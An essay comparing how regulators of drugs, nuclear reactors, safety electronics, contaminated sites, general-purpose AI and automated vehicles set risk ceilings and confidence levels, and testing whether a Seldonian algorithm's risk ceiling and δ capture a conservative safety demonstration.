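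By 2018, eight drugs had completed outcome trials under the guidance. None of the trials showed an increase in the main measure, which usually combined cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, and some showed a reduction. Semaglutide, for example, significantly reduced these events in SUSTAIN-6, a trial designed only to rule out a large increase.

The trials also revealed harms outside the main measure. More patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, and more patients on canagliflozin had amputations. A drug could therefore meet both numerical limits and still have a serious side effect. The FDA might not have learned of these harms without the large trials that the limits required.

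In October 2018, the advisory committee voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring outcome trials, The Hospitalist reported. The close vote is understandable, because eight trials without an increase in heart risk are encouraging but limited evidence. Even if the drugs tested were a random sample of new diabetes drugs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such drugs that raise heart risk would be 31%.

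The FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020. The official notice, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), explained that none of the outcome trials so far had found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events. The replacement draft, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), also cites the committee's view that trials after approval should respond to signs of risk in a drug's development, not follow a "one-size-fits-all approach".

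The draft specifies how much data a company should collect instead of what the confidence interval must rule out. It asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. The trials should include at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over 65, and 500 with moderate to severe kidney disease. If there is reason to suspect a particular risk, a company may still need enough events to rule it out. For other drugs, there is no longer a ceiling or a δ for heart risk, and reviewers have to judge whether the data are reassuring.

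### Nuclear reactors and the 95/95 practice

A loss-of-coolant accident begins when a pipe breaks and a reactor loses water faster than the normal supply can replace it. An emergency system must then cool the fuel. Engineers cannot test this system by repeatedly breaking the main pipe of a working reactor, so they use computer models to calculate what would happen and check the models against smaller experiments.

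The legal limits are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46). The calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). The regulation also limits cladding oxidation and hydrogen production, and it requires that the core remain coolable. A company that uses a realistic model must account for the model's uncertainty, so that there is "a high level of probability" of staying within the limits, but the regulation does not give a percentage. It also allows an older method that uses prescribed pessimistic assumptions and has no confidence level.

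In the guide *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accept a 95% probability of meeting the limits, mainly because engineers already used this level for similar questions about heat and water flow. The guide does not require a confidence level for its basic method, but notes that other methods may need one. The second 95% in "95/95", which is the confidence level, became common with one such method, based on a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Martin and Nutt (2011), in *Perspectives on the application of order-statistics*, identify the meaning of "high level of probability" as one of the main questions in the debate over these methods.

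### Why 59 runs are enough

Wilks's method works as follows:

1. Give each uncertain input, such as the reactor's initial power or the performance of a pump, a probability distribution.
2. Draw a random value for every input and run the model to find the highest cladding temperature in that simulated accident.
3. Do this 59 times, with new random values each time.
4. Take the highest of the 59 temperatures. The plant passes if it is no more than 2,200 °F.

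The aim is to find a temperature that at least 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Call the exact temperature with this property the 95th percentile. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below it, so the probability that all 59 do is

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

In the other 95.2% of cases, at least one run reaches the 95th percentile, so the highest temperature is a valid upper bound on it. With 58 runs, the confidence would be 94.9%, just under the required 95%. The calculation does not depend on the shape of the temperature distribution.

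This is the exact binomial safety test with no harmful events allowed. A harmful event is a run above 2,200 °F, the risk ceiling is 5%, and δ is 0.05.

As with other small tests, good designs often fail. If the temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,700 °F and a standard deviation of 200 °F, the 95th percentile is 2,029 °F and only 0.6% of runs exceed the limit. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that for a normal distribution the 59-run bound typically lies 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, while the true 95th percentile lies 1.645 above it. The typical bound in this example is about 2,163 °F. An analyst can reduce the gap between the bound and the true percentile by planning more runs and allowing a few to exceed the limit.

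| Runs | Runs allowed above 2,200 °F | Chance that this plant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 69% |
| 93 | 1 | 89% |
| 124 | 2 | 96% |

All three tests give at least 95% confidence, but the analyst must choose one beforehand. If the analyst drew a new set of 59 after each failure, a plant at the 5% ceiling would pass at least one of three sets about 14% of the time.

*Rank statistics and bootstrap*, from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, explains that analysts adopted the 59-run method in the 1990s because each calculation took so long on the slower computers of the time. The paper proposes using several hundred runs instead, which gives a more precise estimate of the 95th percentile.

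The limits on oxidation and hydrogen complicate the calculation because a run might meet one limit and break another. If the analyst only wants to know whether a run meets all three limits, 59 runs that do so are enough, just as a Seldonian user can merge several constraints into one. But a standard extension of Wilks's method needs 124 runs to calculate an upper bound for each result such that all three bounds hold together for 95% of runs. The NRC guide allows a simpler approach if the company can show that meeting the temperature limit ensures that the other limits are met with at least the same probability.

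### What the nuclear confidence level leaves out

In Wilks's method, the 95% confidence level accounts only for the uncertainty from using a limited number of computer runs, not for errors in the model or the input distributions. More runs take only computer time, whereas a Seldonian algorithm usually needs more real-world data. For a nuclear analyst, having too few experiments is therefore a much more serious problem than having too few runs.

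The other 95% is meant to cover uncertainty about the model, which a Seldonian δ leaves out. The NRC expects companies to estimate the model's errors by comparing it with experiments of different kinds and sizes, justify the distribution of each input, and account for differences between a small test facility and a full reactor. Companies may set an input to a pessimistic value instead of giving it a distribution. The result can still be wrong if they overlook something.

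The 5% ceiling applies after an accident has begun. Companies must consider breaks up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system, but the NRC lets them do the full uncertainty analysis for only the worst break if they can show that it covers the others. If such a break happened once in 100,000 years of operation (an invented figure), a 5% chance of exceeding the temperature limit would mean exceeding it once in two million years. A 5% ceiling on a risk that people faced every day would be far less strict.

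If the company finds an error in the model after passing the test, and the error changes the calculated temperature by more than 50 °F, it must report the error within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. If the corrected result breaks a limit, the company must propose immediate steps to bring the plant into compliance. The regulator can also restrict a plant's operation if the analysis does not meet the requirements. A Seldonian algorithm has no comparable step for an assumption that is found to be false after the policy is in use.

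These rules may soon change. The NRC's 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would broadly revise reactor licensing, and an NRC presentation lists 10 CFR 50.46 and the emergency cooling criteria among the parts affected.

### Failure data in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, sets a target for how often a safety system may fail. Engineers calculate the system's failure rate from those of its components. The 2010 edition requires a confidence level of at least 70% for the component data, which corresponds to a δ of at most 0.3.

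Suppose a type of valve runs for a million hours without a dangerous failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is 1.2 per million hours at 70% confidence and 3.0 at 95%. The lower confidence level is less lax than it looks, because a system contains many components and errors in independent estimates partly cancel out. But the 70% applies to each component's data, so a regulator cannot infer from it how confident to be that the whole system meets its target.

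Another route through the standard does set a confidence level for the whole system. Engineers who use it must account for the uncertainty in their data and keep improving the system until they are more than 90% confident that it meets the target. After a failed test, they therefore improve the design instead of returning No Solution Found.

For software, an annex describes statistical testing at 95% and 99% confidence. For a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the software must handle about 3,000 demands successfully at 95% confidence, or about 4,600 at 99%. The test inputs must resemble those in real use, the tests must be independent of each other, and the tester must be able to detect every failure.

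In addition to these numbers, the standard specifies how engineers should design, review and test a system, and how much backup its hardware needs. Many of these requirements address design mistakes, which a count of random hardware failures would not reveal.

### Average concentrations at hazardous waste sites

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses hazardous waste sites under its Superfund cleanup programme, it uses a confidence level for one input, the average concentration of a contaminant in the soil. Someone who lives or works on contaminated land for years comes into contact with many parts of it, so their long-term exposure depends on this average. In its 1992 guidance, the EPA tells assessors to use a 95% upper confidence limit on the average because they can only estimate it from samples.

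For example, if ten soil samples have an average of 20 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram and a standard deviation of 15, the limit from Student's t is about 29. With 30 samples and the same average and standard deviation, it is about 25. Sparse data make the site look more dangerous, so assessors have a reason to collect more samples. According to the guidance, fewer than ten samples from an area usually give a poor estimate of the average.

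The assessor then combines the concentration with figures for how much soil people swallow, how long they stay and how toxic the chemical is to estimate the cancer risk. The EPA compares this estimate with a range of 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. It chooses some of the other figures cautiously, but they do not share a confidence level. The final risk therefore has no stated δ, even though one of its inputs does.

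A failed comparison also has different consequences from No Solution Found. People may already be exposed to the soil, so doing nothing may not be safe. The assessor may collect more samples, or the EPA may require a cleanup, possibly of land that was actually within the limit.

With very few samples, the upper confidence limit can exceed every measurement. Three samples of 5, 10 and 60 milligrams per kilogram have an average of 25, but the limit from Student's t is 76. Under the 1992 guidance, assessors then use the highest measurement, 60. This avoids using a concentration higher than any measured at the site, but the 95% confidence no longer applies when the data are scarcest.

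## Regulators that ask for caution without a confidence level

Many safety regulators limit a risk, or require it to be acceptable, without saying how sure anyone must be that the true risk meets the requirement. The rules in this section cover British industry, US nuclear safety goals, general-purpose AI and automated driving, and none of them sets a δ for the overall risk. Regulators rely on pessimistic assumptions, safety margins, several layers of protection, independent review, monitoring after approval, and a burden of proof on the applicant.

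### How HSE reads a risk estimate

British nuclear operators estimate accident risk with a probabilistic safety analysis, which traces how equipment failures and human mistakes could combine to release radioactivity. The 1992 revision of HSE's report on nuclear power stations gives a simplified example in which the pumps that feed water to the boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. Both then fail together about once in 10 million years. Assessors would accept that as remote enough, unless whatever stopped the pumps could also disable the shutdown system.

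A full analysis contains thousands of these sequences. Some of the figures come from failure records and others from engineers' judgement, so HSE warns against taking a total of 1 in a million a year literally. It means the risk is about a hundred times smaller than risks people know from experience, such as the 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in a traffic accident. An estimate this rough can show that a plant's risk is far below a limit, but not that it is just below one.

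HSE also allows for factors that its analysis leaves out. In its 1988 report, it calculated the chance of an uncontrolled release as about 1 in a million a year. Because the analysis could not then quantify some factors, such as certain human errors, HSE concluded that the real chance was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. This factor of ten is a judgement about model uncertainty. It cannot be converted into a confidence level, because no sample supports ten rather than five or twenty, but it does allow for errors that a larger sample would not reveal.

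A similar gap separates the tolerability limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, from the benchmark of 1 in 100,000 that HSE adopted for new nuclear stations. HSE chose the benchmark because new stations could broadly achieve it, not as an allowance for error. Even so, a station estimated to be at the benchmark could have a true risk ten times higher than the estimate without exceeding the limit.

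In the 2001 document, HSE also proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE does not specify how certain the operator's estimate must be.

### Sparse data, doubtful models and ignorance

HSE distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty. For sparse data, it mentions confidence limits as an established technique but does not set a level. It also recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption to see how much the result moves. When the model is in doubt, as when engineers disagree about which equation describes the growth of a crack in a pressure vessel, HSE relies on peer review and openness to rival hypotheses, and on expert judgement when nobody can test the hypotheses properly.

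Ignorance is harder to deal with because it means nobody has thought of a factor that matters. HSE responds by involving people from many disciplines and exposing its reasoning to other views early.

If there is good reason to expect serious harm but too little evidence to assess the risk, HSE applies the precautionary principle. Assessors construct credible scenarios, ranging from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, and assume the harm will occur. For example, they may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and control it strictly. Without data, an upper confidence bound on the probability of harm is 100%, which is equally pessimistic. But a Seldonian algorithm would then have to return No Solution Found, whereas HSE can allow people to use the chemical under strict controls.

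HSE also points out that frequent inspections of a critical component reduce the uncertainty about whether it will fail, but do not make it less likely to fail unless someone acts on the findings. Likewise, if a policy fails a safety test with 1,000 episodes and passes with 5,000, its risk has not changed.

### Pessimistic assumptions

Risk assessors often calculate the risk to a hypothetical person instead of a real one. For nuclear sites, HSE gives three examples:

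- a child who is always in the house nearest to the site
- someone who regularly eats the largest plausible amount of the local food most affected by discharges
- someone who stays at the point of highest dose throughout a release, in the worst weather

If the risk to these people is tolerable, it should also be tolerable for the real neighbours, including the few who live closest. An average could hide the risk to those few.

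The caution in such an analysis depends on how many pessimistic assumptions the analyst combines. Suppose a radiation dose is the product of several independent quantities, each with a log-normal distribution and a 5% chance of exceeding three times its median. The table shows the effect of setting every quantity to three times its median.

| Uncertain quantities | Calculated dose, relative to the median dose | Dose with a 5% chance of being exceeded | Chance that the true dose exceeds the calculated one |
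|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 9 times | 4.7 times | 1% |
| 4 | 81 times | 9 times | 0.05% |

With four quantities, the analyst has in effect used a confidence level of 99.95%, although nobody chose that level. The figure is also correct only if the list of quantities is complete and their distributions are right. An analyst who is very pessimistic about four quantities and overlooks a fifth may still underestimate the dose.

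Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, warns that over-conservatism is relatively common and can make a safety case larger, more complex and more expensive than it should be. HSE notes the argument that decisions based on worst cases can alarm the public or lead to spending out of proportion to the benefit. Uneven conservatism can also mislead an operator about priorities. If the estimate for one accident is 81 times too high and the estimate for another is only 3 times too high, the operator may spend its money on the wrong accident.

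### Conservative analysis and best estimates

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, asks for both cautious and realistic calculations. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) call for a conservative approach in design basis analysis, which checks whether the safety systems can cope with each fault that designers must plan for. For a yes-or-no check like this, overestimating the dose errs on the side of safety.

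A probabilistic safety analysis is meant instead to add up the risks from many accidents and show which ones matter most. Here ONR prefers best estimates, which its guide for inspectors describes as giving the "most realistic and accurate description of the fault" that the model and the analysts' knowledge allow. The principles also call for sensitivity studies of doubtful assumptions.

ONR compares the resulting risks with numerical targets. For the yearly risk of death from accidents to someone off the site, the upper level is 1 in 10,000 and the objective is 1 in a million. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety submission for the UK EPR reactor, uses the objectives as its design targets. If a best estimate just meets the objective, the true risk could be a hundred times higher before it reached the upper level, so the gap between the two figures gives some of the protection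 against underestimation that a confidence bound would.

These texts are changing. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a new edition issued for consultation, and the UK Government's *Ways of Working* (2025) sets out principles for applying the duty to reduce risks in the nuclear industry. In June 2025, HSE said it was moving its tolerability framework to web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

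### Comparing a mean with the limit

The NRC set safety goals for US nuclear plants in a 1986 policy statement. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that an average person near a plant already faces, and plant operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. If other accidents kill about 5 people in 10,000 a year, the first goal comes to 5 in 10 million. The NRC treats these figures as goals and does not require each plant to prove it meets them.

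The NRC chose to compare the goals with mean estimates. It argued that cost-benefit analyses usually use means and that a mean is the correct figure for comparing risks of death. It added that analysts still need to understand the important uncertainties and quantify them as far as is reasonable.

The mean here is the total probability of harm described earlier. Analysts can also find a 95% bound, which they believe the risk has a 5% probability of exceeding. Unlike the upper confidence bound in a safety test, this bound depends on their beliefs as well as a sample.

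The table compares the two for four hypothetical plants. Each plant has a median risk of 1 in 10 million a year, and the goal is 5 in 10 million. The first three distributions are log-normal.

| What the analysts believe about the risk | Mean, per 10 million | 95% bound, per 10 million | Which figure meets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that it is over 3 times the median | 1.2 | 3 | Both |
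| 5% chance that it is over 10 times the median | 2.7 | 10 | Only the mean |
| 5% chance that it is over 100 times the median | 50 | 100 | Neither |
| 97% chance that it equals the median, 3% that a hidden fault makes it 1 in 10,000 | 31 | 1 | Only the 95% bound |

The mean is usually below the 95% bound. For a log-normal distribution, the mean is higher only if the bound is more than about 220 times the median. But in the fourth plant, a small chance of a serious fault raises the mean to 31 times the bound. The bound does not reflect the fault, because the fault lies in the 5% that the bound leaves out.

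Therefore, neither figure is always more cautious. A mean reflects how bad the worst possibilities are, but it can depend almost entirely on the part of the distribution that analysts know least about. If they lowered the probability of the hidden fault from 3% to 0.1%, the mean would fall to 2 and meet the goal. Ordinary test data could hardly show which probability is right.

Means are also easier to add. Suppose ten independent accident sequences each have a 10% chance of occurring at a frequency of 1 in a million a year, and otherwise have a negligible frequency. The 95% bound for each is 1 in a million, so adding the bounds gives 10 in a million. But it is very unlikely that more than three have the higher frequency, so the 95% bound on the total is 3 in a million. The mean for each is 0.1 in a million, and adding the means gives the correct mean for the total, 1 in a million. This is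 a practical reason to prefer means in an analysis with thousands of sequences.

### Protection that does not depend on the estimate

Regulators also require precautions that work even if the risk estimate is wrong. In HSE's example of the boiler pumps, an assessor who finds the emergency water supply too unreliable may ask for a second emergency system. A power cut could stop both, so the assessor may want one to run on electricity and the other on steam. This is part of defence in depth, in which several separate layers of protection must fail before an accident becomes serious. HSE notes that systems designed for foreseen failures will also cover some that the designers overlooked.

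The layers help less if the same mistake can defeat several of them. During the serious accident at the American reactor Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the signals and switched off the emergency cooling system. HSE is most concerned about actions like this, which undermine several protections at once.

Regulators can also be cautious by limiting the reliability an applicant may claim. In 1992, HSE considered a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand the lowest that anyone could justify for safety-critical software. It therefore required a computer system for shutting down a modern reactor to have a simpler, conventionally wired backup. A learned insulin policy could have a similar backup, such as a separate device that stops the pump when blood sugar is low, whatever dose the policy sets.

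Margins of strength deal with events too rare to estimate well. HSE required modern nuclear plants to withstand any earthquake with a yearly chance of at least 1 in 10,000. For stronger earthquakes, it wanted major components to be strong enough that the plant would probably do better than estimated. It did not ask for a calculation of every possible event.

In ordinary workplaces, HSE starts from established good practice, whatever the estimated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even if someone uses the machine only briefly. A small business therefore does not need statistics to know what to do. But good practice may not exist for a new technology. It can also go out of date, so HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires the company to demonstrate that the practice it follows is relevant and current.

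### The applicant's burden of proof

A company that wants to run a British nuclear plant needs a licence before construction starts. It must write a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the plant is safe enough, and persuade the regulator's assessors to accept it. If the evidence is too weak, the project stops or changes. A Seldonian safety test likewise rejects a candidate policy when the evidence for its safety is too weak, but an assessor can also ask why the company chose a particular model or left out a particular accident.

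Even when a risk is below the tolerability limit, British law requires a company to reduce it further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose an improvement costs £3 million and would prevent harm worth £2 million. The cost exceeds the benefit, but a regulator could reasonably require the improvement if the risk was close to the limit. The rule gives some protection when a risk has been underestimated, because the company must sometimes pay for improvements that do not look worthwhile.

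Approval is also provisional. Under the system HSE described in 1992, operators periodically shut down each power reactor for inspection and could not restart it without the inspectors' consent. They also had to report significant incidents and, if they wanted to run a plant beyond an agreed period, review all of it against modern standards. These checks can reveal wrong assumptions that a test before approval would have missed. They work best when problems develop slowly or cause minor incidents first.

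Together, these means address much more than sampling error, but they do not give the assessor a clear criterion for when a safety case is cautious enough. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same case, and neither could settle the disagreement by calculating a bound.

### The safety margin in the EU's AI code

In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of the most capable models, which may pose large-scale risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

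The signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They normally define risk tiers by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above the model's present level. They then decide whether each risk is acceptable after including a safety margin. The margin has to allow for limits, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of risk, for example because a model becomes more capable after the assessment
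- the assessment itself, for example because the testers did not bring out everything the model could do
- the safeguards, for example because users find ways around them

The Code specifies neither the size of the margin nor a confidence level. It also lets companies express a risk estimate in words, such as "moderate", so there may be no number to which a confidence level could apply.

Such a margin might have to cover more than sampling error. Suppose a company places a model in a dangerous tier if it can complete 50% of a set of difficult laboratory-planning tasks, and decides to act at 35%. If the model completes 70 of 200 tasks, its score is 35% and the 95% upper bound is about 41%. Sampling error therefore accounts for about 6 of the 15 points. The other 9 must cover better prompting, later improvements and any difference between the tasks and real laboratory work. A company that calculated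 only the upper bound would leave these out, and one that chose 15 points without a calculation would have to explain why 15 was enough.

Under the Code, a company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, generally use independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and monitor the model after release. These duties resemble those of a nuclear operator, but HSE sets the tolerability limit for nuclear operators, while a signatory to the Code proposes the criteria its own model must meet. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how closely the AI Office examines those criteria.

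### Acceptance criteria for automated driving

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. It gives an indicative figure of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation for putting a system on the market, but attaches no confidence level to that figure. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the system poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

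Adding a confidence level would make the rule very demanding. By the rule of three, reaching 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. The regulation instead combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, rather than to meet a death rate. Whether a collision counts as preventable depends partly on what a competent and careful human driver could do. If another car cuts in and such a driver could brake in time, the system must avoid the crash too. An engineer can check this in a single simulated or staged manoeuvre. But passing a set of these tests does not show how often the system will meet situations the tests left out.

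Both sets of rules therefore also require manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and report safety problems. At the EU's indicative rate, a thousand vehicles running ten hours a day would cause about one death every three years, so an authority that relied on deaths alone could take many years to notice that the true rate was twice as high. Minor collisions and near misses are more frequent, so they can reveal a problem sooner if they have the same causes as the fatal crashes.

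## Whether the two numbers capture a conservative demonstration

A regulator that limits a risk without naming a confidence level still expects the applicant to be cautious. A risk ceiling paired with a required confidence level might be a precise way to write that expectation down. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A regulator wants errors of estimation to fall on the side of safety.
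2. Comparing an upper confidence bound with the ceiling makes them fall on that side.
3. Refusing to return a policy puts the burden of proof on the applicant.
4. δ makes the degree of caution explicit, so other people can audit it.
5. The two numbers therefore express what regulators mean by a conservative demonstration.

To test each premise, suppose a company asks a medical regulator to approve a learned insulin-dosing policy. The regulator allows severe low blood sugar (below 54 mg/dL) on at most 1% of days and requires 95% confidence that the policy meets this limit. The company runs a supervised trial with 1,000 patients and counts one randomly chosen day for each, which keeps the days independent. Severe low blood sugar occurs on four of the 1,000 days. The estimated risk is 0.4%, and the policy passes because the exact binomial upper bound, 0.91%, is below the limit.

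### Erring on the side of safety

Regulators often want errors to fall on the safe side. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes that Congress and the US federal courts have in some important cases allowed or required regulation based on conservative assumptions.

Critics reply that too much caution is also an error that harms people. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA worries far too much about errors of commission, such as approving a harmful drug, compared with errors of omission, such as keeping a good drug from patients. They think the agency's wish to avoid blame makes this worse. In the insulin case, doctors can identify the patients harmed by a wrongly approved policy, but if the regulator wrongly refuses the policy, patients go on having low blood sugar under their old treatment, and few people would connect that with the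 refusal.

This is a serious criticism of what regulators want, but the premise claims only that they want it. Regulators also have good reason to be somewhat cautious. The company designs the trial, chooses which version to submit and profits from approval, so its risk estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

The premise does not hold for every regulator. The NRC, for instance, compares its safety goals with mean estimates, so it would not need a confidence level. The argument therefore applies only to regulators that require applicants to meet a limit with a margin.

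### What the upper confidence bound covers

Requiring a bound is clearly better than comparing a bare estimate with the limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an AI system that counts as acceptable because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. The example has no confidence level. If the score were a failure rate from 50 tests, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.29 and the system would fail. With 200 tests, the bound would be about 0.23 and the system would pass.

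The same paper includes confidence bounds on harm rates among the arguments a developer can use. It warns that these bounds are sensitive to the choice of metric, to biased data, and to the assumptions that tests are independent and that conditions stay the same. This warning is also the main objection to the second premise. In the insulin case, the bound of 0.91% accounts for chance variation in which 1,000 days were sampled, but not for glucose sensors that miss some lows or patients who exercise more at home than in a supervised trial.

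A defender of the two numbers can answer that the regulator should allow for the other errors by requiring a margin below the ceiling. Suppose the sensors may miss a quarter of severe days, and everyday life may raise the risk by half. The true risk could then be twice the measured risk (1.5/0.75). To keep the true risk below 1%, the company would have to show that the measured risk is below 0.5%. With four severe days, its trial of 1,000 patients would no longer be enough, and it would need about 1,830.

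The regulator still needs evidence for the size of the margin. Thomas and colleagues recommend running more realistic simulations before any clinical use of their method. The simulations might include physical activity and a more accurate delay between an injection and the change in blood sugar that the pump measures. They could show whether a factor of 1.5 for everyday life is reasonable, but they would not produce a confidence level for it.

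A margin also works only for errors that multiply the measured risk. Suppose the calculator reduces each dose to allow for insulin still active from earlier injections, but a programming mistake makes it misjudge the timing when the clocks go forward in spring, so it gives every user too much insulin that day. A trial in June would not reveal the fault, and no multiple of the measured risk would account for it. If all 100,000 of a company's users had a severe low that day, the yearly average would rise by only 0.27 percentage points, from 0.4% to about 0.67%. The policy would still meet the ceiling, and the confidence level would still be correct.

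In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) acknowledge a similar weakness in their proposal. They want developers to support compliance with the EU's AI Act by showing that a statistical upper bound on a system's failure rate is within a limit set by a public authority. The authority also defines the range of inputs that the resulting certificate covers. They warn that if the authority defines that range badly, the certificate may ensure only "compliance against a flawed metric".

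The second premise therefore holds for sampling error. With margins, it also holds for errors whose size someone can estimate, but not for faults that the trial could not have revealed.

### Refusal and the burden of proof

A Seldonian safety test puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If the company's trial is too small, the policy fails even if the trial had no severe days, and the regulator does not have to show that the policy is dangerous.

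This protects patients only if their present treatment is tolerable. Sunstein (2003) argues more generally, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. If the present treatment caused severe lows on 2% of days, a rule that banned any treatment not shown to be below 1% would ban both the present treatment and the new policy. Stopping insulin altogether would be worse than either. A Seldonian algorithm avoids this problem by never testing the present policy against the ceiling, which is reasonable only if someone has already judged that policy acceptable.

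The regulator could address this by also comparing the new policy with the present treatment. If the new policy was clearly safer but had not yet met the ceiling, the regulator could allow it under close supervision while the company collected more data. This would be sensible, but it would depend on a judgement about the alternatives that neither the ceiling nor δ includes.

No Solution Found is also less informative than a regulator's refusal. In one diabetes experiment, Thomas and colleagues required that the new policy not increase the time a simulated patient spent with high blood sugar. They checked all 27 candidates and found that each one either broke this constraint or lowered the expected return. The algorithm correctly returned No Solution Found in every trial, and more data would not have changed that. But it also returns No Solution Found when a good policy exists and there are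 too few data to prove it. They list as an open question how an algorithm could indicate which of these has happened. A regulator's assessor would normally tell the company whether to run a larger trial or change the policy.

### Repeated attempts

A company that fails the test can change its policy and try again. Levy and Perl include this in their proposal and call it a recertification loop. If a car's braking system fails because of glare at certain angles, the developer can retrain it on those conditions and resubmit it. This is a good way to improve a system, but each new test is also another chance to pass by luck.

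Suppose the insulin company submits a series of versions, all with a true risk just above 1%, and tests each on a new group of 1,000 patients. The regulator could allow the full δ of 5% in every test, or divide it equally among all the attempts.

| Attempts | How the regulator applies δ | Severe days allowed per trial | Chance that at least one bad version passes | Chance that a policy with a 0.2% risk passes a given trial |
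|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full 5% | 4 | 2.9% | 95% |
| 5 | Full 5% each time | 4 | 14% | 95% |
| 5 | Shared | 2 | 1.3% | 68% |
| 20 | Full 5% each time | 4 | 44% | 95% |
| 20 | Shared | 1 | 1.0% | 41% |

Sharing the error budget solves the problem only if the regulator knows about every attempt, and it makes each test harder for good policies too. The company should register each trial before enrolling the first patient, and state the version of the policy, the definition of a severe day, the number of patients and the number of severe days allowed. Trials that it stops early or never publishes should also count. The regulator also has to decide when a modified policy is a new product, because otherwise the company could get another 5% error budget by changing the name.

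Each attempt should also use new patients, because the guarantee fails if the company revises its policy and tests it on the same records. Thomas and colleagues leave for future work two tools that might reduce the amount of new data needed. A reusable holdout limits how much a developer can learn from repeated tests on the same data. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold at once with the chosen probability, however often someone checks them.

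Another approach is to require two independent successes. According to *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), the FDA typically accepts a drug's effectiveness after two successful controlled trials at the 0.05 level, or one robust multicentre trial at the 0.005 level. A version of the insulin policy with a risk just above the ceiling would pass two trials in a row only 0.08% of the time, while one with a 0.2% risk would pass both about 90% of the time. Registration still matters, because a company that secretly ran 20 trials of a bad policy would have an 11% chance of at least two successes to submit.

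### Who decides to apply

The company usually knows more about its policy than the regulator does. Hossain and colleagues model a similar situation, in which companies know more than the regulator about how effective their products are. The regulator announces a threshold, and each company then decides whether to apply and how large a trial to run, based on the cost of the trial and the revenue from approval.

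The same reasoning applies to safety. If approval is worth $100 million to the insulin company and a trial costs $2 million, a policy just above the ceiling is worth submitting, because its 2.9% chance of approval brings in $2.9 million on average. If the trial cost $4 million, the company would lose money on average by applying. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that if weak applications are profitable, they could overwhelm the regulator and multiply its statistical errors. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) notes that a regulator sees data only from the companies that choose to apply, so their choices affect its error rate.

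In the model by Hossain and colleagues, a company whose product is worse than the existing standard always chooses the smallest trial allowed, which is a good reason for the regulator to set a minimum size. An insulin policy with a true risk of 2% would pass the trial that allows no severe days among 299 patients 0.24% of the time. It would pass the trial that allows up to four among 1,000 patients only 0.0015% of the time, although both trials have δ = 0.05.

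A stricter threshold discourages bad applicants, but it can also deter companies with good products that are expected to earn little, such as drugs for rare diseases. Hossain and colleagues applied their model to three categories of drugs and found that the common threshold of 0.05 fitted the median revenues well. That result may not hold for learned policies. A company can test a policy in a simulator thousands of times for almost nothing, so the cost of testing would not discourage bluffing. The regulator would then depend much more on registration and a shared error budget.

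The third premise therefore holds only if the regulator controls repeated attempts and has some way to deal with a dangerous present treatment.

### Caution as a published number

The best argument for the two numbers is that anyone can see them. In Levy and Perl's scheme, the authority publishes the acceptable failure rate before testing begins. The developer can then work out how many samples it needs, and an independent assessor can repeat the test without access to the model's internals. If the second test contradicts the first, the certificate is in doubt. A safety case that describes a plant's assumptions as "suitably conservative" is much harder to check this way.

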